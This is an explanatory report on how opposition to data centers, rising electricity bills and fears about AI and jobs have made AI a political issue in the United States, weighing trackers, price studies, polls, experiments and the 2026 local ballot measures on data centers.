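# Data centers, electricity prices and job fears as drivers of AI's political salience

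## How data centers, electricity bills and jobs became grievances, and what the records show

A data center is a building full of computer servers. The largest new ones train and run AI models, and a single one can use as much power as a city. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) reports that American data centers used about 4.5% of the country's electricity in 2024, more than double their consumption five years earlier. Projections of their share in 2030 range from 9% to 17%.

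Since 2025, data centers have helped bring AI into ordinary American politics. Residents fill town meetings to try to stop them. Households and businesses suspect that their electricity bills are paying for someone else's servers, and workers worry that the software running on those servers will replace them. It is less clear whether these grievances matter enough to voters and politicians to change how governments regulate AI, or whether the resulting rules make the most advanced models any safer.

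### What salience is

Salience is how much an issue counts for people when they vote, or for politicians when they act, as distinct from what they think about it. Surveys measure it in two ways. In a most-important-issue question, respondents choose one top issue, so AI competes with prices, health care, immigration and other issues. In a factor rating, respondents rate how much a named issue mattered, and they can rate several issues as very important. Factor ratings therefore tend to be much higher, and the two kinds of results are not directly comparable.

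An issue can have broad support but little salience because agreeing with a pollster takes no effort. Roughly 70% of Americans oppose having a data center near them, according to a Gallup poll, but most of them do not live near a proposed one and vote as they do for other reasons. A few hundred residents who care about a single rezoning, however, can matter more to a town council than a large majority with a mild opinion. AI's influence on voters is also hard to measure. A voter who turned against an incumbent over her electric bill will probably name the cost of living as her top issue, so a tally of top issues would miss any role the data center played.

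### The local backlash

The most widely quoted measure of the backlash began with Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers May 2024 to March 2025. The group reviewed local news, government filings, petitions and officials' statements in 28 states and found that $18 billion worth of projects had been blocked and another $46 billion worth delayed amid local opposition.

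The numbers then grew quickly. Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* counted 20 projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone. Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* put the total for 2025 at $156 billion, though the same page also gives $152 billion. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. During that quarter, active opposition groups increased from 396 to 833, across 49 states, according to Rogelberg's *Data center hate is snowballing* (2026).

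The totals have not risen steadily since. *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (TechSpot, 2026) reports 45 projects and $68 billion for the second quarter of 2026. A different tracker, Relae, counts only cancellations that followed community pushback. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives Relae's third-quarter total as 16 projects with an estimated $64 billion of planned investment, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 through formal denials or zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

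The dollar totals warrant some caution because they add up the values that developers announced, and a few very large projects dominate them. In the first report, one Arizona project by the developer Tract accounts for $14 billion of the $18 billion blocked. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and three months later announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. The Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, accounts for $24.7 billion of the $46 billion delayed. Together, the two projects make up about three-fifths of the original $64 billion.

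Data Center Watch also uses "delayed" loosely, for any project whose timetable has slipped while the developer still seeks approval. Its list includes a $3 billion Virginia campus that the county had already approved. Some of the cases date from 2022 and 2023, before the stated research period.

Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays on opposition alone would oversimplify, since grid connections, permits, incentives and market conditions also hold projects up. In Wake County, North Carolina, for instance, the developer of a 250-megawatt site blamed zoning changes when it withdrew, but residents had been petitioning and protesting for months.

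*Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* (Levy, 2026) describes 10a Labs, which owns the tracker, as an AI security consultancy. The company sells the project-level data behind its recent totals, so outsiders cannot check those as easily as the first list. A list of blocked projects is also biased in the other direction, because it misses projects that nobody proposes once a town has barred data centers. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium on data center development in August 2026 without having received any proposal, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

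The number of projects and groups is probably a better measure of opposition than the projects' value. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of disrupted projects nearly quadrupled while their value rose by about a third, which suggests that opposition spread to many more projects, and to smaller ones.

In October 2025, developers pulled a data center from the town agenda in Matthews, a suburb of Charlotte, North Carolina, after Mayor John Higdon told them it faced unanimous defeat. The project would have funded half the town's budget, and the developers had promised environmentally friendly features. Higdon told Levy that messages from residents ran "999 to one against" and that any member who voted for it "would no longer be in office". He gave up a large sum of money for the town because he expected residents to vote on this one issue. That is a clear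 example of political salience, though it involves only one site in one suburb.

The complaints are mostly local. Data Center Watch lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and lost green space as common themes. In districts with large projects under consideration, 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed them were Republicans and 45% were Democrats, but most large developments are in Republican-leaning states, which skews the comparison. Secrecy adds to the complaints. In Hermantown, Minnesota, the city released emails confirming that officials had already known about a proposed campus for a year. None of these objections depends on what an AI model can do, and most would apply equally to a data center used for other purposes, such as storing photographs.

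### How a data center changes a household's bill

Of all these complaints, the bill reaches furthest beyond the neighborhood. A new data center can raise it through three separate charges.

The wholesale price is what utilities and retailers pay generators for electricity. A grid operator meets demand by using the cheapest power plants first, then more expensive ones. In most organized markets, the most expensive plant needed sets the price for all the others. A data center that runs day and night adds demand that the operator meets with more expensive plants, which raises the price for every buyer, including those whose own use has not changed.

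In some regions, the grid operator also pays power plants a capacity price to be available at times of peak demand. The operator forecasts the peak some years ahead and buys enough commitments to supply power to cover it. When the forecast rises faster than companies build plants, the capacity price goes up, and customers pay for it through their bills.

Network charges pay for lines and substations. If a utility builds a substation mainly for one customer but recovers the cost from all its customers, households pay part of it. *The Infrastructure Equation* (Rogers, Ota and colleagues, 2026), a report on data centers in Georgia, warns of this cost shift where regulators have set no clear standards. Large-load tariffs, which are special rates and contracts for very big users, are meant to prevent it.

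A new data center can also lower other customers' rates, because much of a power system's cost is fixed. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). It must charge 10 cents per kWh to cover them. If a data center buys another billion kWh and existing plants and wires can supply it, the utility spreads the same $1 billion over 11 billion kWh, and the charge falls to about 9.1 cents. But if the utility has to spend $150 million a year on new equipment to serve the data center, the charge rises to about 10.5 cents. In this example, the charge stays at 10 cents if the new equipment costs $100 million a year, because that adds 10 cents of cost for each additional kWh sold.

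Watten and colleagues write that, as long as nothing prevents new construction, average electricity prices fall when generating one more kWh, including the capacity needed to back it up, costs less than the present average price. The argument over bills is largely about whether these conditions still hold.

### Two studies that point in opposite directions

Official price data up to 2024 show no obvious sign that data centers drove up electricity rates. Federal figures that Watten and colleagues cite show average rates rising 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, while core consumer prices rose 5.8% a year, so electricity was roughly flat after inflation. In California, average prices rose nearly 40%, largely because of wildfire costs, though the state added comparatively few data centers. In Virginia, where data centers use over 20% of the electricity, rates rose about as much as the national average.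 But households pay bills that aren't adjusted for inflation, and 5.2% a year is noticeable after rates grew only 0.2% a year from 2014 to 2020.

Comparisons like these cannot establish causation. Developers look for places where they expect electricity to stay cheap, which would make data centers appear to lower prices even if they had no effect. Watten, Bistline and Blanford therefore needed a factor that influences where data centers are built but has no other connection with electricity prices, and they chose the length of interstate highway in each state under the 1947 national plan. Fiber-optic cables tend to run along interstates, and data centers are built near the cables. Highways also bring people and business, so the researchers control for each state's population and economic output.

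One analysis of data from 2015 to 2024 estimates that residential rates fell by about 0.4% for every 10% increase in data center capacity. That works out to an estimated 6% fall for the average residential customer between 2019 and 2024.

The estimate that rates fall 6% when data center capacity doubles relies on highway mileage to predict capacity. The F-statistic for that prediction is 7.8 in the preferred version, below the customary threshold of 10. A test that remains valid with a weak predictor gives a range of 1.4% to 12.1% for the fall in rates. Restricting the data to 2019 through 2024 raises F to 21.6 but halves the effect, which would make the 6% fall a little under 3%. A separate test for an immediate effect finds none, which the authors take as a sign that the benefit needs time to build up.

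The method has another weakness that a higher F-statistic would not fix. The 1947 plan never changes, so it cannot be used to compare a state with itself over time. The estimate instead relies on comparing different states in the same region, and on the assumption that population and output capture whatever else distinguishes states with many highways. Ordinary regressions without the highway plan put the effect close to zero. It seems fairly safe to conclude that data centers did not push up average residential rates in those ten years, but it is much less certain that they lowered them by several percent.

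Affiliations also matter a little. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that gets much of its funding from utilities, which gain from selling more power. Bistline works at Watershed, a climate software company.

In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modeled the Texas grid with 371 data center projects that are operating, under construction or planned, each at its reported location. Together, the projects total 38.9 gigawatts (GW) by 2030. The model calculated the cheapest mix of new plants, storage and lines to serve them from May to October, when Texas demand peaks.

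In the main case, which uses 2023 weather, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kWh. Higher wholesale prices account for 1.12 cents of that, and charges for reinforcing the transmission network make up the other 0.52. A home that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay $16.40 more each month, or about $98 over the six-month season.

The result moves with the assumptions:

| Case in the Texas model | Increase, cents per kWh | Monthly cost at 1,000 kWh |
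|---|---|---|
| Main case, 2023 weather | 1.64 | $16.40 |
| Range over the weather of 2019 to 2023 | 1.28 to 2.26 | $12.80 to $22.60 |
| New gas plants allowed beside the data centers | 0.92 | $9.20 |
| Data centers left out when transmission costs are shared | 1.87 | $18.70 |

Developers announce more than they build, so the actual load may fall short of 38.9 GW. Halving the load would cut the wholesale part of the increase by only a little more than a third, from 1.12 to 0.71 cents. Zhou and colleagues, of Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, say their figures are not forecasts of actual bills. The model leaves out winter, as well as data centers that supply their own power, and fixed-price contracts would delay the effect for many Texans.

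Much of the conflict between the studies comes from the different amounts of new capacity they consider. Watten and colleagues observed 21.3 GW of new data center capacity across the contiguous United States in ten years, while the Texas scenario would add about 31 GW to existing capacity in one state by 2030. The data centers in the national study connected to a system that had spare capacity after years in which demand had hardly grown. Texas would be adding load while buyers face a backlog for gas turbines and persistent shortages of transformers, and while tariffs have raised the price of solar panels. Watten and colleagues point out these constraints and caution that they could reverse their result.

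Some disagreement remains. The 1.64 cents combines a higher wholesale price and a charge for new lines, but leaves out the savings from spreading the cost of existing lines over more sales. Those savings are central to the case that data centers lower bills. A full estimate for Texas would have to include them, and might be lower.

### Where scarcity already shows

The clearest sign that the slack is running out is in the capacity prices of PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, DC. Those prices had already jumped to a record for the year beginning in June 2025, an increase that Zhou and colleagues attribute mainly to data center growth. Customers began paying those charges as the local fights were multiplying.

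PJM's July 2026 capacity auction for 2028/2029 secured 138,318 megawatts of generation, according to PJM Interconnection's *PJM Capacity Auction Procures 138,318 MW of Generation Resources* (2026). Prices hit the auction's cap and the shortfall in reserves grew, as Howland reported in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026). A price at its cap understates scarcity because it cannot rise any further as supply gets shorter.

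Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates how much data centers contribute to capacity auction costs. It attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost to them, according to Howland (2026), in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*. Data centers account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. Any such estimate depends on a judgment about what prices would have been without data centers, but the monitor has no commercial interest in power sales or data centers.

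Some of the demand behind these prices does not exist yet, because PJM buys capacity against a forecast that includes data centers developers may never finish. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast, warning of billions in unnecessary costs. PJM expects the shortage to last. It says data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038 and has proposed a special auction to fill the gap, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026).

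Households in PJM territory in 2026 therefore have better grounds for complaint than the national record up to 2024 suggests. The evidence is weaker in much of the rest of the country.

### Jobs

No official monitor estimates AI's effect on jobs the way one estimates data centers' effect on capacity auction costs. Researchers have to infer it by comparing jobs that are more exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do more of their tasks, with less exposed jobs. They look especially at young people, since a firm can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone.

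The most worrying result comes from the United States, where *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The paper did not find displacement across the workforce. In France, *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible drop in total headcount. Permanent hiring can fall without reducing headcount if fewer people leave their jobs or if employers turn to temporary contracts.

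Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics (November 2026) reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a weak market for beginners in general. A general slump does not explain the American figure as easily, because that figure is a gap between groups, and a slump that hit every age and occupation equally would not produce one. But something other than AI may have hit the same occupations at the same time. For example, higher interest rates after 2022 hurt software firms that had hired heavily when borrowing was cheap.

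## What surveys and experiments show about public concern

Public opinion on data centers has changed much faster than the data on prices and jobs. The news outlet Heatmap has asked registered voters four times whether they would support or oppose a new data center near where they live. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (Wu, Han and Ren, 2025) reports that 44% were in support and 42% opposed in August 2025, and later reports put support at 43%. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026 and 75% in August 2026, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). More than six in ten of the 2,045 voters in the August 2026 survey said they would strongly oppose one.

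Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) follows registered voters over a slightly earlier period and asks about three distances. Each cell gives support first, then opposition:

| Where the data center would go | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
| In the respondent's local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | about 25% / 65% |
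| On property near the respondent's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | about 18% / 74% |

These two series are not independent, because Embold Research, which conducts Heatmap's polls, is part of Change Research. But other pollsters found the same trend. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), opposition among adult citizens rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July (n = 1,320). In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), opposition to data centers within three miles of home rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.

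The level of opposition is harder to measure than the trend. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports 71% opposition in a poll from March 2 to 18, 2026, 22 points more than Annenberg's spring survey found at about the same time. Gallup offered four answers, from strongly favor to strongly oppose, with no neutral option, while about 30% of Annenberg's respondents took neither side. Support was only about six points higher in Gallup's poll, so it seems that most people without a firm view oppose a data center when they have to choose. Gallup also asked specifically about "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", but the mention of AI probably matters little, since local opposition hardly differed when Change Research tried its April question with and without AI in it.

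Some polls found much less opposition. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a June poll in which 38% supported a data center near their home and 34% opposed it. Only 8% of the opponents knew of one near them. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports 46% opposed and 26% in favor in August, though data centers still had the least support of ten types of local development. Most other polls from the second half of 2026 found more opposition, including the 57% in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* in late November. "Seven in ten" fairly describes how people answer when they have to take a side, but it overstates how many hold a settled view.

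Opposition to data centers is bipartisan but stronger among Democrats. In *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), University of Massachusetts researchers report that 65% of the 1,000 adults they surveyed in August 2026 opposed data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. Gallup also found a partisan gap, with 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed.

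### What opponents object to

When the Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% cited harm to the environment and 15% cited their quality of life. One respondent feared that a data center would drain the region's water reserves. In response to an open-ended Gallup question in April, half of opponents mentioned resource use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs, including utility bills, the general cost of living and taxpayer money. Most of the remaining concerns were about AI itself.

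More people express concern about bills when the pollster mentions them. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 58.8% of 1,000 respondents said higher energy or water prices would be on their mind. In Change Research's December survey, 65% were "very concerned" about the effect on energy prices. A prompted answer shows that people accept a complaint as reasonable, but an unprompted one is better evidence that they were already thinking about it. Some questions also use loaded wording. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July survey of 2,202 registered voters for an advocacy group, found 77% concerned about agreements "negotiated without public input, sidelining voters who deserve a say", a description that few people would probably say left them unconcerned. Still, people do raise secrecy without prompting. In *The Infrastructure Divide*,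 Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) classified 34.2% of the opposing arguments in Reddit discussions as being about contested siting and secrecy, second to resource use at 42.8%, though Reddit users are not a representative sample.

It is less clear whether people are judging data centers themselves or the industry behind them. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) argues that they are judging the data centers. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025, people who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. That link was about half as strong after accounting for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. Expected quality of life was nearly three times as important as any other factor. The political scientist Stephen Ansolabehere,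 who designed the survey, concludes that people judge data centers much as they judge other large industrial projects. But people who dislike a project for any reason will tend to say that it would make the area worse, so their answers about quality of life come close to restating their opposition rather than explaining it.

By contrast, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia, connects reactions to data centers with views of AI. Its researchers ran a randomized experiment comparing data centers with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. They concluded that people weigh the pros and cons of the other three, but judge the whole AI industry when the proposal is a data center. Henson's *Texans’ Opposition to Data Centers Aligns with Their Ambivalence Toward AI* (2026) makes the same connection in Texas.

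The Annenberg results suggest that opposition to data centers reflects more than people's views of AI. Opposition was about as high among heavy users of AI (60%) as among people who had not used it in the past month (64%), although heavy users were much less negative about what AI would do to the country. From spring to summer, local opposition also rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same (42% and 39%). The Virginia finding could still be right if people resent the companies rather than the technology. Timing may also matter, since the Salata survey predates most of the swing.

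### Who gets the blame for electricity bills

In Morning Consult's tracking poll in spring 2026, 69% of voters blamed AI data centers for rising household electricity prices. That was up 15 points from October 2025, when data centers were the least-blamed factor on the list, according to Tampa Free Press' *Lights Out?*. Blame was much lower in a Noble Predictive Insights survey of 2,569 registered voters, conducted for The Center Square (2026) on March 2 to 5. In that survey, 15% blamed AI data centers, and another 22% said companies were using them as an excuse to raise profits.

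Most of that gap comes from the question format, which also explains why factor ratings run higher than most-important-issue questions. In Morning Consult's October poll, about 54% of voters blamed even the least-blamed factor, so they must have been able to blame several causes at once. The shares that The Center Square published for its causes add up to roughly 100%, as they would if each voter picked one.

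A Pew Research Center survey from March 16 to 22, the same month as The Center Square's, shows this more directly (Kennedy and Kikuchi 2026, *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills*). Pew asked people whose home energy costs had gone up to rate each of six possible reasons. Data centers were rated a major reason by 43% and a minor reason by another 23%, so 66% gave them at least some of the blame, close to Morning Consult's figure. The most common major reason, at 64%, was utility companies wanting to make more money. The "major reason" shares for all six add up to 222%, so the average respondent saw more than two major reasons.

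Data centers again rank lower when people have to name the main cause of higher bills. Conservative Energy Network (2026) found in May that 18% of voters chose data center demand, behind utility profits and pricing (23%) and fuel costs (19%). So around two-thirds of Americans think data centers have contributed to higher bills, but only about one in six consider them the main cause.

It is also debatable whether the 22% in the Center Square poll who think companies are using data centers as an excuse should count as blaming data centers. The pollster, Mike Noble, adds them to the 15% and concludes that about a third of voters blame data centers. But these voters may well believe something else raised their bills. They might want regulators to look at the utility's profits and have no strong view about data centers.

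The increase in blame on data centers looks real, since it appears in repeated polls. *The Backlash to the Boom* (Meyer, 2026) reports that the share of Americans saying data centers had helped drive up power prices rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in late May 2026. Voters moved toward this view even though national price data up to 2024 give it little support. In Pew's survey, 26% weren't sure whether data centers had affected their bills at all, which is reasonable since bills don't list the causes of price changes.

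Support for stopping construction also depends on whether pollsters offer another way to deal with the energy shortage. In the same May poll, Heatmap found that majorities of Democrats (66%), independents (58%) and Republicans (55%) favored a national moratorium. But when Morning Consult asked voters to choose between halting construction and expanding the energy supply to keep up, 45% preferred to keep building and 39% wanted to stop.

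### Fear for one's own job and for everyone else's

More people think data centers are good for local jobs than think they are bad, but far more expect AI to harm employment overall than to help it. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026), a January survey of 8,512 adults, 25% said data centers were mostly good for local jobs and 15% said mostly bad. Among the minority in Gallup's poll who favored a data center nearby, 55% mentioned job opportunities. But when Annenberg asked about AI's effect on employment and jobs in general, the share expecting a negative effect was 46 points higher than the share expecting a positive one. Of the 13 areas Annenberg asked about, only privacy and children's safety online had more negative results.

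People are also more pessimistic about the job market than about their own prospects. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) found that 64% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use in the Workplace* (Pew Research Center, 2025), only 32% of workers expected fewer opportunities for themselves. The two questions also differ in other ways, and the gap may well have changed since the interviews were conducted in 2024.

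The evidence on which of these fears goes with wanting more regulation is only indirect. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Support for regulating AI was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, but occupation made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people in all kinds of work share the concern about losing jobs, but the result is also consistent with job fears having little to do with why people want regulation. People who expected AI to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety over innovation, but AI could affect them in many ways besides job loss.

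*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) suggests that job fears may lead to political discontent rather than demands for AI regulation. The Google DeepMind-supported survey asked 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India what they value in their work. Workers who mainly valued the pay had the most negative view of AI's political impact and were the most favorable to redistribution. But political pessimism and the belief that the political system is "rigged" rose most steeply with the expectation that AI would harm jobs in their industry among workers who valued purpose, community or status. Paying people who lose their jobs might therefore leave much of the resentment in place. These are correlations, and pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politics.

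### What the experiments test

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between hypothetical proposals with randomly assigned features. Each proposal favored innovation or safety, relied on government or the companies themselves, and operated nationally or internationally. Because the features were assigned at random, the difference in how often people chose proposals with and without a given feature measures that feature's effect.

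People's strongest preference was for safety over innovation. They chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps for government over company authority and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Americans preferred safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

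The researchers tested AI in the workplace, policing and warfare separately. People favored safety by similar margins in all three, but in the workplace they had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by companies. That is a little surprising if job fears are driving people toward government intervention, and it means job rules have less public support than you would expect from the general enthusiasm for regulation.

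"Safety" is also a broad term. The experiment presented it as a general aim to weigh against innovation, and did not ask about testing advanced models before release or reporting incidents. Someone worried about layoffs and someone worried about losing control of a powerful model could both choose the safety option. The experiment also varied the proposals but not people's worries, so it cannot show whether heavy news coverage of electricity bills would change those choices.

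In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk about human extinction draws attention away from problems such as bias, as critics had argued. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which was higher to begin with. So concern about one AI risk does not necessarily reduce concern about another. But this result is about the effect of catastrophic warnings on concern about immediate harms, and the reverse effect is the one that matters for data center politics, where the everyday grievance comes first. The experiments also measured concern rather than support for particular rules.

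The closest thing to a direct test is *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. When asked about a local data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% opposed it and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, opposition fell to 38% and a majority was in favor.

A 19-point drop is large, and it suggests that at least some opponents would accept a data center in exchange for rules on AI. The evidence would be stronger if a third version had offered a different concession, such as a guarantee against higher electricity bills. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether safety rules have a special appeal or whether any concession would have reduced opposition. The test also doesn't show whether talk of bills and jobs changes support for model safety rules,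 because it measures only how offering those rules affects opposition to a data center. Answering that question would take an experiment that showed some people stories about bills and others stories about layoffs, then asked all of them about testing and releasing advanced models.

The best evidence so far on whether anger about data centers readily turns into demand for AI regulation comes from Annenberg's two surveys. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in about four months, but the share of respondents who said government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. If the anger readily turned into demand for regulation, that share would probably have risen at least a little. However, it was already high, and the question measures opinion rather than salience, so it would not detect people who began to vote on a view they already held.

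## What elections and ballot measures show

Elections can show whether people have begun to vote on these views. The first contests to draw national attention came in November 2025, when Democrats won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia and ousted two Republicans from the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. Electricity costs were a key issue in all three states, according to Levy, Bedayn and Lichtenberg's *Voter fury emerges over skyrocketing electricity bills as AI stokes demand* (2025).

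Georgia provides the best evidence of the three, because regulating electricity is a large part of the commission's job. A typical Georgia Power customer was paying $175 a month after six increases in two years. Peter Hubbard, one of the winning Democrats, accused the Republican commissioners of "rubber-stamping" the increases. He also questioned whether data centers would pay their share of the utility's $15 billion plan to generate more power. But voters could object to their bills without blaming data centers, and some may have voted by party, since Georgia prints each candidate's party on the ballot.

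The governors' races are harder to attribute to electricity. Good Morning America (2025) reported that about half of Virginia voters named the economy as the state's top issue, while taxes and the economy led in New Jersey. SSRS (2025) found that 22% of Virginia voters lived with a federal employee or contractor during a year of federal cuts, and that these voters backed the Democrat, Abigail Spanberger, by 65% to 35%. In both states, more people said they were voting to oppose President Trump than to support him, according to CBS News (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with data centers in mind.

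### Local measures in 2026

Ballot measures show voters' views on data centers more directly. In April 2026, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, chose to require a public vote on tax increment financing districts above $10 million, according to Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026). Cities use these districts to fund development, including data centers, with the extra property tax it generates.

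On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local data center measures, according to the election reference site Ballotpedia. The side opposing data centers won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported or eased construction, according to Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026).

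The approved measures included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Others set zoning requirements or gave voters a say over projects above a certain size. All of the approved measures dealt with land, power and procedure, and none addressed layoffs or the safety of AI models.

*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) used a separate tracker with six more measures and put the result at 46 of 47. Ballotpedia's tally for the whole year up to November 13 also happens to be 46 of 47 (McCauley, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, 2026). Most of the contests were lopsided, and the restricting side took 73% of roughly 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn four rezonings even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

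Support for restrictions depended on how concrete the question was. The side favoring restrictions averaged 81% when residents voted on whether they wanted data centers, 79% when they voted on a specific project, and 51% on five measures about procedure that never mentioned data centers.

The exception among those five was in Harwood, North Dakota, where residents voted 325 to 105 against requiring an independent technical review and a public hearing before the city approved a large industrial project. Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, notes that the measure would not have affected the large data center that Applied Digital was already developing there. The mayor said the requirements would have been a financial burden for a small city and could have affected other businesses. Supporters put much of the blame for the measure's defeat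 on a campaign against it, according to Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026). The result is therefore weak evidence of whether Harwood wants more data centers.

### What self-selected towns can show

The towns that voted were not a random sample, because a measure usually reaches the ballot after residents collect signatures or a council responds to complaints. A town whose residents welcome a data center has little reason to hold a vote. The contests can also be one-sided. Governing reports that when Monterey Park, California, voted on a ban in June 2026, the developer had already withdrawn and the measure had no formal opposition. The 260,000 votes are also well under 1% of the turnout in a midterm election.

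Still, these towns may not be much more hostile to data centers than the rest of the country. They probably stood out more for having something to vote on than for their opinions. The restricting side's 73% is close to the 76% of voters nationwide who told exit pollsters they opposed a data center in their community. The political scientist Nathaniel Persily also saw little difference between the Democratic and Republican areas that passed restrictions.

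The ballot measures are weaker evidence of how much the issue matters to voters in other elections. A Republican could vote against a data center and for a Republican member of Congress on the same ballot, without having to decide which mattered more. Most of these voters had also come to the polls for the midterms anyway. The organizers who collected the signatures clearly cared a great deal, but they were far fewer than the voters.

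Opponents also don't win every vote they force. On December 1, 2026, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center project, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). Opponents had put the two bond ordinances on the ballot with 425 signatures each. Construction had already begun, and the vote was on the financing rather than whether to build. Harwood also had a project moving ahead. Two cases are weak evidence, but people may see less point in resisting a data center once it is on its way.

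### Why exit polls and issue rankings disagree

Candidate races are harder to interpret, because some poll figures count only voters who called the issue "crucial" and others add those who called it a major factor. In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, including 23% who chose "crucial". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. The networks have shared exit polls in the past, so these may well be the same interviews. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) describes a separate survey of about 80,000 voters, in which about one in four called AI data centers "crucial", close to NBC's figure.

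But in an October NBC News poll, only 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country, Reason reports. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI ranked last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. The survey firm TrueDot used both kinds of question in a late October poll of 1,952 registered voters, according to Lundry.

| Survey | What respondents said about data centers or AI | Share |
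|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | Crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Influenced their vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | Crucial factor | about 25% |
| NBC exit poll | Crucial factor | 23% |
| NBC October poll | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
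| TrueDot, whole sample | Most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% |

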